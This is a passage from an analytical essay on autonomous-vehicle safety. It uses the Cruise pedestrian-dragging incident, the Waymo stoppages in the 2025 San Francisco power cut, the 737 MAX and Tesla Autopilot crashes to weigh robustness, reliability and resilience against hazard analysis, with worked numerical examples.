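Failure rates alone would probably not have exposed the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 1 to 10 times per 100 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human driving leads to 77 reported injuries over the same distance. A robotaxi fleet could have this flaw and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

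On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days after the suspension. It also recalled the software in 950 cars. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

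With the new software, the car would have stayed where it was after the impact. The recall did not address the seconds before the impact, when the car had also driven badly. Koopman's timeline shows that it sped up while the woman was crossing its lane. It then predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but never took into account that they might collide. It could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

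### The power cut of December 2025

Cruise's remedy was to keep the car still, but a stationary car can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and a surge in these requests created a backlog.

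On this account, the individual cars were fairly robust and reliable, since they usually handled dead traffic lights. But the fleet was not resilient, because it relied on staff to recover, and all the cars needed their help at once.

In a hypothetical example, 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If cars send 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. On an ordinary day, with 10 requests a minute, the same staff would answer almost at once, so measuring their usual response time would not reveal the problem.

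A car that stops is unlikely to hurt its passengers, so a hazard analysis of one car might well accept stopping as the fallback. If the analysts also included the fleet, the remote staff and the people who need the street, such as an ambulance crew, they would ask what happens if hundreds of cars wait too long at the same time. They might then add the constraints that a car must not wait where it blocks an intersection and that the company must stop sending cars into an area without power.

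Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. California's regulators said they were looking into the incident. Most of these details come from the company, so they deserve more caution than the findings on Williston.

### A missing backup on the 737 MAX

Systems without a learned component can have the same gap. Holmes and Kannan give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the MCAS software so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors and pilots would need little retraining.

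A second sensor to check the first could have made MCAS more robust, but somebody first had to see the need for one. Holmes and Kannan trace the crashes to an incomplete hazard analysis.

### Conflicts among the properties

Robustness, reliability and resilience sometimes conflict. For example, making the emergency brake's detector more sensitive to unusual-looking people will also make the brake activate for more shadows and plastic bags.

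Suppose someone steps in front of the car once every 1,000 hours, half of the pedestrians the detector misses get hurt, and one in 200 false stops causes a rear-end collision that injures someone. The table compares three settings over a million hours of driving, again with invented figures.

| Detector setting | Missed pedestrians | False stops | Injuries from misses | Injuries from false stops | Total injuries |
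|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| Medium | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| High sensitivity | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 50.05 |

The most sensitive detector misses the fewest pedestrians but injures the most people. A manufacturer that measured only how often the brake fails when needed would choose it. To choose the medium setting, the team needs to list both hazards and estimate the harm from each.

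Manufacturers face this choice. According to NHTSA, the Tesla and the Mercedes classified objects in a way meant to avoid false braking, which helps explain why they ignored unusual targets. Uber added its one-second delay in Tempe for much the same reason. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a later recall, Cruise warned that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

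Retraining creates a conflict between fast recovery and proven behaviour. Suppose a known flaw causes two dangerous misses a week across a fleet, and validating the repaired detector takes three weeks. Waiting for validation means six more misses. An update released immediately might contain a new flaw that causes 30 misses before anyone notices. If the chance of this is 10 percent, immediate release causes three misses on average and is the better choice, but at 30 percent the average rises to nine and waiting is better.

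The team can often avoid this gamble by restricting the system while it tests the repair. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road and installed the new software on supervised test cars first. This removed the danger immediately but delayed the service's recovery.

Stopping protects one vehicle but may endanger others. In 2016, if a driver ignored every warning, Autopilot stopped the car in its lane and switched on the hazard lights. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, called this kind of design "very troubling" in a statement attached to the NTSB report, because a stopped car on a fast road makes serious collisions much more likely. He asked whether carmakers should avoid forms of automation that have no "graceful exit" when something goes wrong.

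### Putting safety into the required function

Defenders of R3 can reply that these examples assume a badly chosen function. If the drone's required function is to spray the field, but never when a person is within 50 metres, then spraying a walker is a failure and lowers its reliability score.

If the required function rules out every relevant kind of harm, P(harm | works) is zero. The formula then becomes

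P(harm) = P(harm | fails) × P(fails),

and the probability of harm cannot be greater than the probability of failure. Reliability now sets an upper limit on harm.

Robustness and resilience also become useful for safety. Take the constraint that a robotaxi that may have hit a person must not move until somebody has checked underneath it:

- The car is robust if it obeys the constraint even when its body blocks the lidar or its map is wrong.
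- It is reliable if it obeys in, say, 9,999 of every 10,000 such collisions.
- It is resilient if it notices that it has moved anyway and stops within half a metre.

Safety constraints can define acceptable degradation in the same way. A robotaxi that waits for two minutes at the kerb might be acceptable, while one that waits for 15 minutes in an intersection is not.

This reply is close to Holmes and Kannan's original claim that R3 supports safety by reducing the risk of harm. Their later definition of safety also requires a systematic search for hazards. Their approach doesn't need the claim that R3 guarantees safety, and is more convincing without it.

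But someone still has to write the constraints. A team that doesn't know about the footpath will leave walkers out of the required function, and the drone will measure as robust, reliable and resilient even if it endangers them. Hazard analysis therefore determines whether those measurements are evidence of safety.

### What the properties still add

Knowing about a hazard is not enough to control it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more advanced driver-assistance system than Autopilot, is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, it either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each crash, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has upgraded its investigation but has not yet concluded that the system is defective. The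 designers evidently knew about this hazard, so a detection function that works in time would help more than repeating the hazard analysis.

Whether a company should put more effort into finding hazards or into controlling them depends on where its injuries come from. Suppose known hazards cause 10 injuries a year and overlooked ones cause 5. If better controls cut injuries from the known hazards to a tenth, the total falls from 15 to 6. Another tenfold cut lowers it only to 5.1, so by then the company should be looking for the hazards it missed.

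R3 also gives some protection against those overlooked hazards. In San Francisco, the car's spinning wheel triggered a degraded mode that may have shortened the dragging by four-fifths. The incident is one of the best arguments for general safeguards that respond to abnormal behaviour whatever its cause, although this one acted only after the car had hit the woman and started to drag her.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

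Investigators could measure these contributions by sorting incidents according to what was missing. NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot is a partial model. The agency examined 956 crashes and set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe
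- 145 cases in which the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one
- 111 cases in which the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident

These groups show what happened, but not which property was missing. If the manufacturer had promised that the system would work on wet roads, a car that slides off one lacked robustness. If the manufacturer had advised against using the system on wet roads, the problem was that nothing stopped the driver from switching it on. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the safety requirements as they stood before the crash. They could then look for patterns such as these.

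| Pattern in the incidents | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Most harm occurs while the system meets all its written requirements | Teams are missing hazards, and better R3 scores would change little |
| Most harm follows a breach of a safety requirement that the team had already written | Teams know the hazards but need more robust, reliable or resilient controls |
| General fallbacks often limit harm from causes that nobody had listed | R3 makes up for some gaps in hazard analysis |
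| Independent investigators often disagree about which property was missing | The definitions are too vague to guide design |

Incident reports alone would overstate the importance of hazard analysis, because they leave out the accidents that R3 prevented. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 sensor faults a year, each of which would injure one person unless a backup caught it. Backups catch 990 of them, so 10 people are injured. Overlooked hazards injure another 40. Investigators would attribute 80 percent of the injuries to poor hazard analysis and might conclude that backups hardly matter, even though backups prevented 990 injuries. A fair comparison would therefore require companies to report every time a backup took over, even when nobody was hurt.
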